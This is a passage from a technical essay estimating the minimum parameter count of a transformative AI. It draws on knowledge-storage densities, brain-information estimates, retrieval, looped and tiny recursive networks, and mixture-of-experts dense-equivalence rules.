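| GPT-5 | 4.1 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 2.0 trillion (0.6 to 6.3) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 trillion | 0.7 trillion | 0.8 trillion (0.2 to 2.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.7 trillion (0.2 to 2.4) |

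Even these ranges may be too narrow. Only a couple of the open models have a trillion parameters or more, so the line is mostly guesswork at that end. An error of one percentage point in a score changes the estimated size by about 16%. A model that declines to answer scores the same as one that doesn't have the fact. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 0.24 trillion in version 4.8, probably because the later versions refuse more questions.

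The finding that recall at a fixed size has not improved over time held up much better. It held in every check in the reanalysis, including separate adjustments for each developer and both ways of scoring. It also matters more for estimating the smallest size of a transformative AI than the estimates for closed models do, because those reflect how much a model recalls rather than how much it needs to.

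### From brain information to parameters

Dividing the estimates of what a human brain stores by the measured densities converts them into parameter counts. Ten gigabytes is 80 billion bits, which requires 22 billion parameters at 3.6 bits each or 40 billion at 2 bits.

| Estimate | Information | At 3.6 bits | At 2 bits | At 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | 10⁹ bits | 0.3 billion | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
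| Zheng and Meister | 5 GB | 11 billion | 20 billion | 40 billion |
| Byrnes, 2023 | 10 GB | 22 billion | 40 billion | 80 billion |
| Byrnes, corrected in 2024 | 100 GB | 220 billion | 400 billion | 800 billion |
| Bartol and colleagues | 59 TB | 130 trillion | 240 trillion | 470 trillion |

The last row converts the storage capacity of the brain's synapses, and the other rows convert the amount of information stored. For a network that has to remember as much as a person, the most useful results are roughly 20 to 40 billion parameters for 10 GB and 200 to 400 billion for 100 GB. Both of Byrnes's figures are upper limits, so a network could need fewer parameters.

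Byrnes's estimate of 10 GB for a person may be too high, because he assumed that GPT-3's knowledge would compress to 100 GB, or 4.6 bits for each of its 175 billion parameters. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-3 could have held only 44 to 79 GB. With the rest of his calculation unchanged, the estimate for a person falls to 4 to 8 GB.

Allen-Zhu and Li guess that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in 7 billion parameters. Byrnes estimates that one person has 8 billion bits of the kind of knowledge a language model has, which is more than half as much. Hardly anyone knows half of Wikipedia, so either Byrnes's estimate is too high or Allen-Zhu and Li's guess is too low. Their guess is the weaker of the two figures, because they don't derive it and it amounts to only 0.7 bits per word.

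The densities also cast doubt on Byrnes's forecast that one 2023 gaming PC, with 24 GB of memory on its graphics card, would probably be enough. At 2 bits per 8-bit parameter, 10 GB of knowledge takes up 40 GB of memory. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits raises the total to 57 GB, because capacity falls faster than the memory needed for each parameter. The model would fit only if it stored less knowledge, looked some of it up, or stored it more densely than the models in these experiments did.

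### Looking facts up

All of these figures assume the network answers from memory. Houliston and colleagues prove that an eight-layer transformer with access to a database can recall any number of facts. The number of parameters it needs depends on how many kinds of question it must handle, such as birthplace or occupation, not on how many people are in the database. The network only has to recognise the kind of question, copy the name into a query and repeat the answer.

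Trained networks also learned to do this. With up to about 1,000 facts, networks with access to the database mostly memorised its contents and did badly when the researchers swapped in a different database. With more facts, they learned to write proper queries, and additional facts then required no extra parameters.

The same reasoning applies to facts that a tool can calculate. *T1* (2025) gives the example of a network that can use a tool to test whether *a* + *b* = *c*, so it doesn't have to store any of the addition table.

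Larger experiments show that this also works with ordinary text. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) moved facts into a database during training and concluded that learning to look facts up is easier than learning the facts themselves and takes much less memory. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 360 million parameters to fetch facts from a knowledge base while it writes. On SimpleQA-verified, a test of short factual questions, it did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. At 2 bits per parameter, the model itself could store only 90 MB.

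But Feldman and colleagues build the knowledge base as part of training the model, so it should count towards the model's size, unlike the ordinary web. Counting it would make the system much larger.

The bound therefore still applies to transformative AI, but only to the facts the system has to hold internally. Since most facts about the world are in some book or database, the bound can't rule out a very small model unless someone shows that a large part of that knowledge has to be in the network.

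### What an expert has to know without looking

Some knowledge probably has to be stored in the parameters, because people can look up only what they know to ask about. A doctor who has never heard of a rare disease won't search for it, and a chemist has to suspect that two substances are dangerous together before checking a handbook. Lookups also take time. In the format that Houliston and colleagues use, the network writes out a whole query to get a one-word answer. A model that needed several lookups per sentence would be slow, and the retrieved documents would soon fill its context window.

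An expert might get by with an outline of many topics and look up the details. Mollica and Piantadosi allowed 300 bits for the meaning of a word. If each topic in the outline took the same amount, a million topics would take 300 million bits, or 150 million parameters at 2 bits each. That is 25 times as many topics as the words they assumed an adult knows. The million is arbitrary, and a system that had to work in every trade might need many times more, but an outline a hundred times larger would still take only 15 billion parameters.

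Training is likely to raise these numbers. An outline of specialist knowledge consists largely of facts that rarely appear in ordinary text, and networks store those at 1 bit per parameter or less. Networks also store facts they could have derived. Developers can reduce both problems by carefully choosing the training text and how often to repeat it.

Skill is harder to measure in bits than facts are. A surgeon's judgement or a mathematician's sense of which approach will work doesn't break down into names and dates, and the biography experiments can't measure it. *Bits That Count* comes closest, by measuring how much usable information a language model takes in during further training. Drawing out an ability the model already had took very little information, sometimes a few bits from a single example, while teaching a new ability to a similar level took orders of magnitude more. A database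 can supply a missing fact during a task, but the network must already have the skill to use it, and that skill also takes up parameters.

Nobody has measured how much knowledge a network must store in its parameters to do expert work. An experiment could train networks with the same search tools and reasoning practice but different amounts of stored knowledge, and find the amount below which their performance on professional tasks starts to fall.

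## How small a model can be if it reasons but stores few facts

A model that can look up most facts still needs parameters for everything else it does. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, thinks a billion or so might be enough. He calls such a model a "cognitive core", which would keep the ability to solve problems but give up most encyclopedic knowledge.

According to Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core*, Karpathy wrote on 27 June 2025 that the industry was moving towards cognitive cores with a few billion parameters, which would run all the time on every personal computer. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, from October 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how big the core of intelligence would have to be. Karpathy replied that in 20 years people could have a very productive conversation with a billion-parameter model. He said it would think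 much more like a person, and would recognise when it lacked a fact and look it up.

### Karpathy's reasons

Karpathy thinks current models are so large because most of the internet documents they train on are rubbish, such as strings of stock-market symbols, and the models spend most of their capacity memorising this material. Developers can't simply delete the knowledge, because demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with it, he wrote in a July 2024 post quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

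His solution is to have large models rewrite the data so that it mainly shows how to think, and then to distil a small model from a much better large one. Models would therefore have to get larger before they could get smaller. He predicted that even GPT-2, whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, would be strong by 2024 standards if trained on perfect data, though it might not retain all the chemistry it was trained on.

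Karpathy also thinks too much memory makes models worse at reasoning. People forget most details, which forces them to look for general patterns. Language models can recite long passages, and he suspects that relying on memorized knowledge makes AI agents worse at problems unlike anything on the internet.

Patel expected the core to shrink to tens of millions of parameters or fewer. He thought a billion was too many because the open model gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters, was already far better than the original GPT-4, which he put at more than a trillion. Karpathy answered that it should take "at least a billion knobs to do something interesting", though it might be possible to go a little lower. Neither estimate comes from a measurement. Karpathy also wanted the model to keep a basic curriculum of knowledge, because a model that looked everything up couldn't think in its head.

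Karpathy also has a smaller economic effect in mind than Cotra does. He expects growth with AI to stay at the roughly 2% a year of the past two and a half centuries, so he isn't claiming that a billion parameters would be enough to speed up economic growth tenfold.

### Facts, procedures and language

A language model's parameters store facts, such as who runs a company; procedures, such as how to check a proof or track down a bug; and the language itself. A cognitive core would need the language and the procedures, but only a basic set of facts.

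Language may need very few parameters. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an adult knows 12.5 million bits of information about English, which would fit in about 6 million parameters at 2 bits each. Language models use far more. A model that represents each of 32,000 tokens as a list of 2,048 numbers needs 65 million parameters to store those lists, not counting any of its layers.

Procedures are harder to count than facts, partly because they don't occupy a separate part of the network. Allen-Zhu and Li found that removing the feed-forward layers made little difference to how many facts a network could hold, although many researchers think of those layers as the store of facts and the attention layers as the part that combines them.

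Developers can try to separate reasoning from stored facts when they design a model. *Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a design in which all the attention layers share one memory made of feed-forward parameters. The team trained a sparse 7-billion-parameter version and an ordinary transformer of the same size on a trillion tokens each. The new design matched the transformer's final score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, after 62.6% of the data. The team suspects that ordinary transformers waste parameters by storing the same fact in several layers. But the new design still keeps all the facts inside the model, so the experiment doesn't show how small the reasoning part could be on its own.

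### Removing memorised text from a trained model

Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, tried to separate memory from reasoning in a trained model (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*). They used OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training text is public.

The method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the parameters shift in a particular direction. Most texts depend on mechanisms such as grammar, so the directions for those mechanisms have high curvature on nearly every text. A memorised passage depends on directions that matter for few other texts, so their curvature is almost flat when averaged over many texts. The researchers measured curvature on about 20 million tokens. They then split the main feed-forward matrices in three late layers into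 components, kept the ones that accounted for 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero.

Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards it could complete 3.4%. Other abilities suffered much less:

| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
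| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The damage to arithmetic was selective. In one word problem, the edited model correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on facts fell most for rare ones. It fell by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but barely changed on countries' largest cities.

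These results support Karpathy's view that reasoning and recitation depend on partly different parameters. They also suggest that the abilities most at risk are ones a search engine or calculator could replace. But the edited model still had 7 billion parameters and could recall most of its facts, so the experiment doesn't show that a small model could reason equally well.

Merullo and colleagues don't know why the model got worse at arithmetic. It may have memorised individual sums, or precise calculation may need parameters that few other tasks use. If the second explanation is right, deleting rarely used parameters to remove facts could also remove rarely used skills.

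### Running the same parameters several times

A network can use the same parameters for several steps of a procedure, as looped transformers do by running the same layers repeatedly for every token. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two such models, with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. With four loops, the models matched ordinary models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. The 2.6-billion-parameter model scored 76.4 on OlympiadBench, compared with 75.3 for Qwen3-8B.

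Zhu and colleagues then tested whether looping helps with facts or with procedures. For facts, they repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiment on networks with 1 million to 40 million parameters. The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter whether or not they looped.

The test of procedures required networks to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions without writing down any steps. On expressions with 24 operations, an ordinary network with 12 layers got 34.8% right. A network with three layers got 11.0% right when it ran its layers once and 92.2% when it ran them four times. Running three layers four times takes about as much computation as running 12 layers once. This is the clearest evidence that repeated computation can replace parameters for procedures but not for facts.

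Looping helps only up to a point. The larger model's OlympiadBench score fell from 76.4 with the four loops used in training to 39.3 with eight. Looping saves memory but not arithmetic. A 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs four times per token does roughly as much arithmetic as a dense model with 10 billion parameters, and more than the 8-billion-parameter model it matches in performance.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the exchange rate in 116 training runs. They added looping to the Chinchilla law by replacing *N* with an effective number of parameters:

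effective parameters = parameters used once + *r*^0.46 × parameters in the loop

Running a block of layers *r* times is equivalent to giving it about *r*^0.46 times as many parameters, or 1.9 times as many for four loops and 2.6 times for eight. For example, a 410-million-parameter model with four loops reached the same loss as a 580-million-parameter model without loops, but took as much compute to train as a model with a billion. Better connections between the loops raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.65, so the gain from looping depends on the design.

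This saving is smaller than the two- to threefold saving that Zhu and colleagues report, probably in part because the loss also measures how well a model predicts facts, which looping doesn't help it store. Schwethelm and colleagues note that, with equal training computation, looped models do worse than non-looped models on tests of knowledge but match or outperform them on reasoning. Zhu and colleagues also compared their models with ones that other companies had trained on different data.

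*Solve the Loop* (2026) cites a report that training one looped model took as much arithmetic as training an ordinary model ten times larger. A developer would accept the extra computation only if saving memory mattered more, as it might on a phone.

### Tiny networks on ARC puzzles

The most striking results for small networks come from ARC, a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after the same transformation. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, which requires almost no knowledge of the world. ARC-AGI-1 is the original version, and ARC-AGI-2 is a harder one from 2025.

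*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) presents a 27-million-parameter network that learns such puzzles from about 1,000 examples. *Less is More* (2025) simplifies it into the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and scores higher. The model keeps a draft answer and a separate working state. A two-layer network updates the working state six times and then the draft once. Repeating this cycle three times gives it the depth of a 42-layer network. During training, it can repeat the whole process up to 16 times on one puzzle, with a correction after each attempt.

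Larger networks did worse when there was little training data. After training on 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles, a two-layer network solved 87.4% of new puzzles, while a four-layer network using a similar amount of computation solved 79.5%. *Less is More* attributes this to overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples too closely to do well on new ones.

The table compares these systems with CHARM, a later system that Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*, and with DeepSeek R1, a large language model from early 2025. The human averages come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

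| Solver | Parameters in the network | All learned parameters, ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-1 score | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 475 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 455 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| CHARM | 14 million | 44 million | 84.0% | 46.7% |
| Average person | – | – | 76% | 60% |

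The headline figures of 27 million and 7 million leave out most of the parameters the two earlier systems learn. When either system answers a puzzle, its network receives only the new grid and a code for the puzzle, not the example grids. The system looks up the code in a table that has a row of 512 learned numbers for every combination of puzzle, rotation or reflection, and colour scheme. Zhao and colleagues counted about 876,000 rows for ARC-AGI-1, or 448 million parameters, 64 times as many as in the Tiny Recursive Model's network.

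The system can't work without this table. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Tiny Recursive Model's score fell from 40% to zero when it was given blank or random codes. The paper suggests that each row acts like a small program that the network runs for one puzzle.

In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, similarly concludes that the 27-million-parameter model learned most of what it needed from each puzzle's own examples. The model scored 31% when trained only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles, and 41% when also trained on 560 other puzzles. It can attempt only puzzles whose codes appeared in its training. On hidden puzzles, after training on their examples, it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2.

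Repeated computation mattered mainly during training. In ARC Prize's tests, letting the model revise its answer once raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight rounds instead of one doubled the score. Once trained, the model needed few of those rounds. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that the Tiny Recursive Model scored 38.3% after its first step and 40.5% after its last. Voting helped it more, raising its score from 29.3% with a single attempt at each puzzle to 40% with a vote over 1,000 rotated, reflected or recoloured versions.

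*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) examined how the 27-million-parameter model solves Sudoku. Its answer to a puzzle usually stayed wrong for many steps, then became correct all at once. The model could solve very hard puzzles but sometimes failed one with a single empty cell, because it had trained only on hard ones. Ren and Liu concluded that it was guessing rather than reasoning. By adding easier training puzzles and giving the model more chances to guess, they raised its accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 96.9%.

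CHARM shows that most of the huge table was unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues had the system learn separate representations of the puzzle, the rotation or reflection, and the colours, and combine them with a much shorter row for each combination. This cut the table from 449 million parameters to 30 million and slightly improved the score. They also assembled programs that generate new examples for all 1,000 training puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. The new examples doubled CHARM's score on that benchmark from 18.6% to 37.2%, and longer training raised it to 46.7%. Much of CHARM's ability thus comes from data generated using rules that programmers had already written out.

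An even smaller system, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). It starts from scratch on each puzzle and trains for about 20 minutes on one graphics card. It can be so small because it doesn't have to store anything from one puzzle to the next.

These systems show that tens of millions of parameters are enough for some difficult reasoning in a fixed format. They are much weaker evidence that a model this small could do science or office work, because a scientist with a new problem can't generate thousands of correct examples from a known rule, as a puzzle designer can.

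### Thinking for longer and looking things up

A language model can also reuse its parameters by writing out its reasoning, since every token takes another pass through the network. For the same amount of arithmetic, a dense model with 1 billion parameters can write about 100 times as many tokens as one with 100 billion. But the smaller model has to write them one after another, and many may be unnecessary. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a puzzle that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while the Deep Think version used 138,000. At 100 tokens a second, the longer reasoning would take 23 minutes.

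Extra thinking can't supply facts that a model has never learned, and it barely helped in Bojie Li's tests on obscure facts. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that software that makes a model check and revise its work can improve reliability, but only if the model already knows enough about the subject.

A small model can search for those facts, and it may use them better than facts stored in its parameters. Patel calculated that Llama 3 70B can store only 0.07 bits in its parameters per token of training text. For each token in its context window, it uses 320 kilobytes of working memory, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares knowledge in the parameters to a hazy recollection of a book read a year ago. This may be why the model that Merullo and colleagues edited did so well when it was given the source text.

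Searching can also save computation. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke gives the example of asking a model for the most important email in an inbox. A large dense model uses all its parameters to answer, including those that store the order of the kings of England. A small model that occasionally searches for background would use far less computation and could run constantly on a phone.

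Long tasks are harder for a small model than single questions, because errors accumulate. If a job has 100 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 90% of jobs, while one that is right 99% of the time completes only 37%. A cognitive core could therefore come close to a large model on short questions and still be a much worse remote worker, unless it was good at noticing and correcting its own mistakes.

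### The case that judgement is made of many patterns

Goedecke doubts that anyone can separate reasoning from knowledge cleanly. People learn a technique from concrete examples and can apply it more generally only after a lot of practice. If a model's reasoning also depends on such examples, removing them would remove the technique. He also cites research by Anthropic suggesting that larger models form broader concepts. In a small model, a question about dogs activates only the concept of a dog, while in a large one it also activates more general concepts such as "animal" or "pet". If good reasoning needs many broad concepts, a small model might reason badly however few facts it stored.

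Facts and procedures can overlap. An experienced doctor, for example, may have learned that a certain combination of symptoms is usually harmless in a young patient but calls for an urgent scan in an old one. That is a fact about a disease and also part of a procedure for treating it. Medical textbooks contain a great many such rules.

If an expert in one occupation relies on 100,000 patterns and each takes 1,000 bits to store, the total is 100 million bits, or 50 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. If 1,000 occupations each needed their own patterns, a model would need 50 billion parameters to store them all. All of these inputs are guesses, and the total would be much lower if occupations shared most of their patterns. But the calculation shows how a billion parameters could be plenty for an expert in one field and far too few for a model that has to do every kind of remote work.

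Developers might avoid storing all the patterns in one model by loading a separate set of parameters for each job. CHARM does something like this on a small scale when it learns an unseen puzzle by training 512 new parameters while its shared ones stay fixed. The minimum size then depends on whether one counts only the parameters in use at one time or all those in storage.

Karpathy and Goedecke agree that the core should keep some knowledge. They disagree about how much it needs and whether better training data can teach a technique without a large stock of examples.

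### How to test the two views

The existing experiments can't settle this disagreement, because Merullo and colleagues left most stored facts in place and ARC puzzles require hardly any. A better test would use a subject absent from the models' training data, so that stored facts couldn't help. One of the tests Merullo and colleagues used does this on a small scale, with a made-up language whose rules appear in the prompt.

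To test models on expert work, researchers could invent a branch of engineering, with a textbook and thousands of worked cases. They would give the textbook to models with 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, all trained on the same general data. Some copies of each model could also search the cases, and others would be trained on them.

If Karpathy is right, models with more than a few billion parameters should do little better than smaller ones once they all have the textbook. If expertise instead consists of many learned patterns, the larger models should gain more from training on the cases, and the smaller models should still do worse even if they can search the cases.

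Larger models also do more computation per token, which could give them an advantage unrelated to storage. The experiment should therefore include small looped models that do as much computation as the large ones. If the looped models perform as well as the large ones, the ordinary small models lacked computation. If they still do worse after training on the same cases, expert judgement probably does need many parameters.

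## Comparing sparse models with dense ones

A looped model does more computation per token than an ordinary dense model with the same number of parameters, while a mixture-of-experts model does less because it leaves most of its parameters unused for any given token. Many of the largest open models are now mixture-of-experts models, so anyone comparing them with dense models or with the brain has to decide which parameters to count.

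### How a layer routes a token

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. Sebastian Raschka's *mixture of experts* describes how the feed-forward part of a mixture-of-experts layer handles a token:

1. A small router gives each expert a score for this token.
2. The router keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores and skips the others.
3. Each chosen expert, which is a feed-forward network of its own, processes the token.
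4. The layer multiplies each expert's output by a weight based on its score and adds the results together.

The output for a token *x* is the sum of *g*ᵢ(*x*) × *E*ᵢ(*x*) over the chosen experts, where *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and *g*ᵢ(*x*) is its weight. The next layer has its own router and experts, so two tokens in the same sentence can go through quite different sets of experts. Mixtral 8x7B has 32 layers with eight experts each, or 256 experts in total.

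Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters rather than 8 × 7 = 56 billion, because the experts in a layer share attention parameters. Using all eight experts per layer (47 billion parameters) instead of two (13 billion) adds six experts per layer and 34 billion parameters. One expert per layer therefore adds up to about 5.7 billion parameters across all layers, and the parts that every token uses have about 1.7 billion.

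A sparse model's total size means little if its router doesn't spread tokens across the experts. In *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, Wael (2026) found that after 100 training steps, most layers of a small network were sending nearly every token to a single expert. The other experts took up memory but did almost nothing. Developers prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven expert use to the training loss, which also worked in Wael's network.

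### Three sizes for Kimi K2

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones. If the question is how much memory it needs, it is equivalent to a dense model with 1 trillion parameters. If the question is how much arithmetic it does per token, it is equivalent to one with 32 billion. An informal rule for capability takes the geometric mean of the two:

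√(1,000 billion × 32 billion) ≈ 179 billion

The largest of these figures is 31 times the smallest, and Kimi K2 is not an extreme case. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists 75 sparse models released up to October 2026, with active shares ranging from 2.9% to 20.8% and a median of 5.5%. Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, with a geometric mean of 540 billion.

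Even a model's total and active parameter counts can be ambiguous. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion parameters per token when generating text but only 8 billion when processing a prompt. Its listed total of 552 billion excludes another 196 billion in a component called Engram.

The geometric-mean rule goes back at least to a Stanford lecture by Albert Jiang, a scientist at Mistral AI, the company that made Mixtral. According to Recall's *Stanford CS25* (2024), an automatic summary of the lecture, Jiang said it could be a good rule of thumb for estimating a model's capability, but that it depends on how well and how efficiently the model was trained. The summary gives no derivation. The rule has since become common in online discussions of which model to run at home, though some users reject it. One of them, coder543, wrote on Hacker News that it was invented years ago and is probably no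 longer relevant.

The rule is still testable. The geometric mean equals the active size times the square root of the ratio of total to active parameters. Under the rule, a model with 9 times as many total as active parameters should perform like a dense model 3 times its active size, and one with 25 times as many should perform like a dense model 5 times its active size.

### Experiments with equal computation

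*Parameters vs FLOPs*, by Samira Abnar and colleagues at Apple and MIT, compared models at fixed training budgets between 3×10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP, varying their total size and the share of experts that were inactive, from none to 98%. With no limit on total size, the sparsest models reached the lowest loss at every budget. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters, so they could be trained on more tokens with the same compute. Within these budgets, adding parameters lowered the loss more than adding computation per token.

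The paper's curves imply that a model with 8 times as many total as active parameters needs about a third of a dense model's training computation to reach the same loss. With 30 times as many, it needs about a sixth. If both models train on the same number of tokens, the equivalent dense models have about 3 and 6 times as many parameters as the sparse models' active counts. The geometric-mean rule gives similar multiples, 2.8 and 5.5.

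*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures the same advantage more directly. It defines efficiency leverage as the training compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute a sparse model needs to reach the same loss. When both train on the same data, leverage is roughly the matching dense model's parameter count divided by the sparse model's active parameter count.

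The team, from Ant Group, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of sparsity, they kept the computation per token fixed and increased the total number of experts, up to 256. Loss fell with every increase, even when only 0.8% of the experts were active. Leverage also rose with the training budget. Dividing the experts into smaller ones helped up to a point, then made results worse.

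They derived a formula from these runs that predicted leverage of more than 7 for a model with about 3% of its experts active and a budget of 10²² FLOP. They tested it with Ling-mini-beta, which has 17.5 billion total parameters and 0.85 billion active ones. Ling-mini-beta had a slightly lower loss than a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, and did slightly better on a range of tests. By the geometric-mean rule, it should have matched a dense model with only 3.9 billion parameters.

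*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trains simple classifiers, called probes, to classify statements as true or false from a model's internal signals. Probes on larger dense models have lower error rates, so a sparse model's error rate can be used to estimate the size of an equivalent dense model. The probe on Qwen3.5 35B-A3B had an error rate of 0.044. The predicted rate was 0.028 for a dense model with the same number of total parameters and 0.089 for one with the same number of active parameters. Interpolating between these on a logarithmic scale gives a dense equivalent of about 13 billion parameters.

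The table compares the rule with measured equivalents. It includes Wael's network, described below, and DeepSeekMoE, which Tian and colleagues cite as performing about as well as a 7-billion-parameter dense model.

| Sparse model | Total | Active | Geometric mean | Measured dense equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | 16 billion | 2.8 billion | 6.7 billion | 7 billion |
| Ling-mini-beta | 17.5 billion | 0.85 billion | 3.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
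| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, truth probe | 34.7 billion | 3 billion | 10 billion | 13 billion |
| Gemma-4 26B-A4B, truth probe | 25.8 billion | 4 billion | 10 billion | 15 billion |
| Wael's network | 21 million | 15 million | 18 million | 20 million |

The rule's estimate is too low in all five cases, by up to about a third. It is a reasonable first guess for a well-designed sparse model, but five cases are few, and three of the measured figures are interpolations.

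### Experiments with equal total size

In small experiments, a dense model outperforms a sparse one that stores as many parameters. This might be expected, since the dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Wael trained three networks on simple children's stories, with the same data and training method. The sparse one had four experts per layer and used two for each token.

| Network | Total parameters | Active parameters | Loss |
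|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, same active size | 14.9 million | 14.9 million | 1.6545 |
| Sparse | 21.1 million | 14.8 million | 1.5788 |
| Dense, same total size | 21.1 million | 21.1 million | 1.5608 |

The sparse network closed about 80% of the gap between the two dense ones. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the three networks ranked in the same order in every run. As training went on, the sparse network pulled further ahead of the smaller dense network and came closer to the larger one.

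*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) reports a much worse result for a more extreme design, in which each expert was a single artificial neuron. The paper measures perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A dense network with equal computation scored 34.49, and one with equal total size scored 29.36. The sparse network scored 33.93, closing only about 10% of the gap in loss between the two dense networks. A version with a standard router, which had five times as many routing parameters, scored 32.76 and closed about a third of the gap.

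When Ternovtsii and Bilak replaced the learned router with a fixed random one, perplexity rose to 35.03, slightly higher than that of the dense network with equal computation. In that design, the extra parameters helped only if the router had learned when to use them. The dense network of equal total size performed better than the sparse one, which is unsurprising because it did 93 times as much feed-forward computation.

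Larger experiments have reversed the result. In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs under Strictly Equal Resource*, Li, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. They compared sparse and dense models with the same total size and total training computation. A sparse model that uses a fifth of its parameters per token can train on roughly five times as many tokens for the same computation. With about 20% of their parameters active, the sparse models beat the dense ones at both sizes. Reusing the same text several times instead of collecting more reduced performance only slightly.

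By that comparison, the sparse model's dense-equivalent size is larger than its total size. This doesn't mean idle parameters are better than active ones, because the dense model would probably catch up if it trained on as many tokens. That would take about five times the computation.

Researchers disagree about the best active share when total size is fixed. Li and colleagues found that 20% was best at both sizes they tested. *Parameters vs FLOPs* found that larger models should be sparser, with almost all experts idle in the largest. Li and colleagues suspect that it got this result because its models, which had up to 30 billion parameters, were trained too little on budgets of about 10²⁰ FLOP. Tian and colleagues studied a different choice. They fixed the computation per token, let total size grow, and found that sparser was always better.

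Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, offer a formula that covers both choices. They ran 446 experiments at Tencent on models with 133 million to 3.4 billion total parameters. Leaving out the terms for the number and type of experts, their law is

*L* = *E* + *a*/*N*^α + *c*/*N*ₐ^α + *b*/*D*^β + *h* × *N*ₐ/*N*

*N* is the total size, *N*ₐ is the active size, and the other symbols mean the same as in the Chinchilla law. The last term is needed because, at a fixed total size, making the active experts bigger leaves fewer experts to choose from. By this law, the best active share is 43% for a model with 20 billion total parameters and 20% for one with a trillion. Including running costs lowers the recommended share to between 5% and 9%.

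The scaling law has separate penalties for total and active size, so adding idle experts can't fully make up for too little computation per token. A sparse model aiming for a given loss therefore has two minimum sizes, one for total parameters and one for active parameters. Nobody yet knows either minimum for a transformative model, because the law was fitted to models hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K2 and the target loss is unknown.

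### Facts depend mainly on total size

Two models with equal loss can be good at different things. Recall of facts depends mostly on total size, because experts that are inactive for the current token can still store facts. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that among sparse models, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in recall of obscure facts, while active parameters explain 41%.

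Controlled tests support the same conclusion. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their biography experiment with sparse networks. As *Saying, Not Knowing* recounts, a network with 32 experts per layer used only 8.8% of its parameters per token, yet a dense network of the same total size could store only 1.3 times as many facts. If the dense network stores 2 bits per parameter, the sparse one stores about 1.5 bits per total parameter, or 17 bits per active one. With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, the dense network could store 1.5 times as many facts as the sparse one.

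*MobileMoE* (2026) found a similar pattern in models small enough for a phone. Its largest model, with 922 million active parameters, averaged 59.8 across a set of tests, compared with 53.3 for the dense Qwen3.5 2B. Sparse models beat dense models of 1 billion to 2 billion parameters by the widest margin on tests of knowledge and reading.

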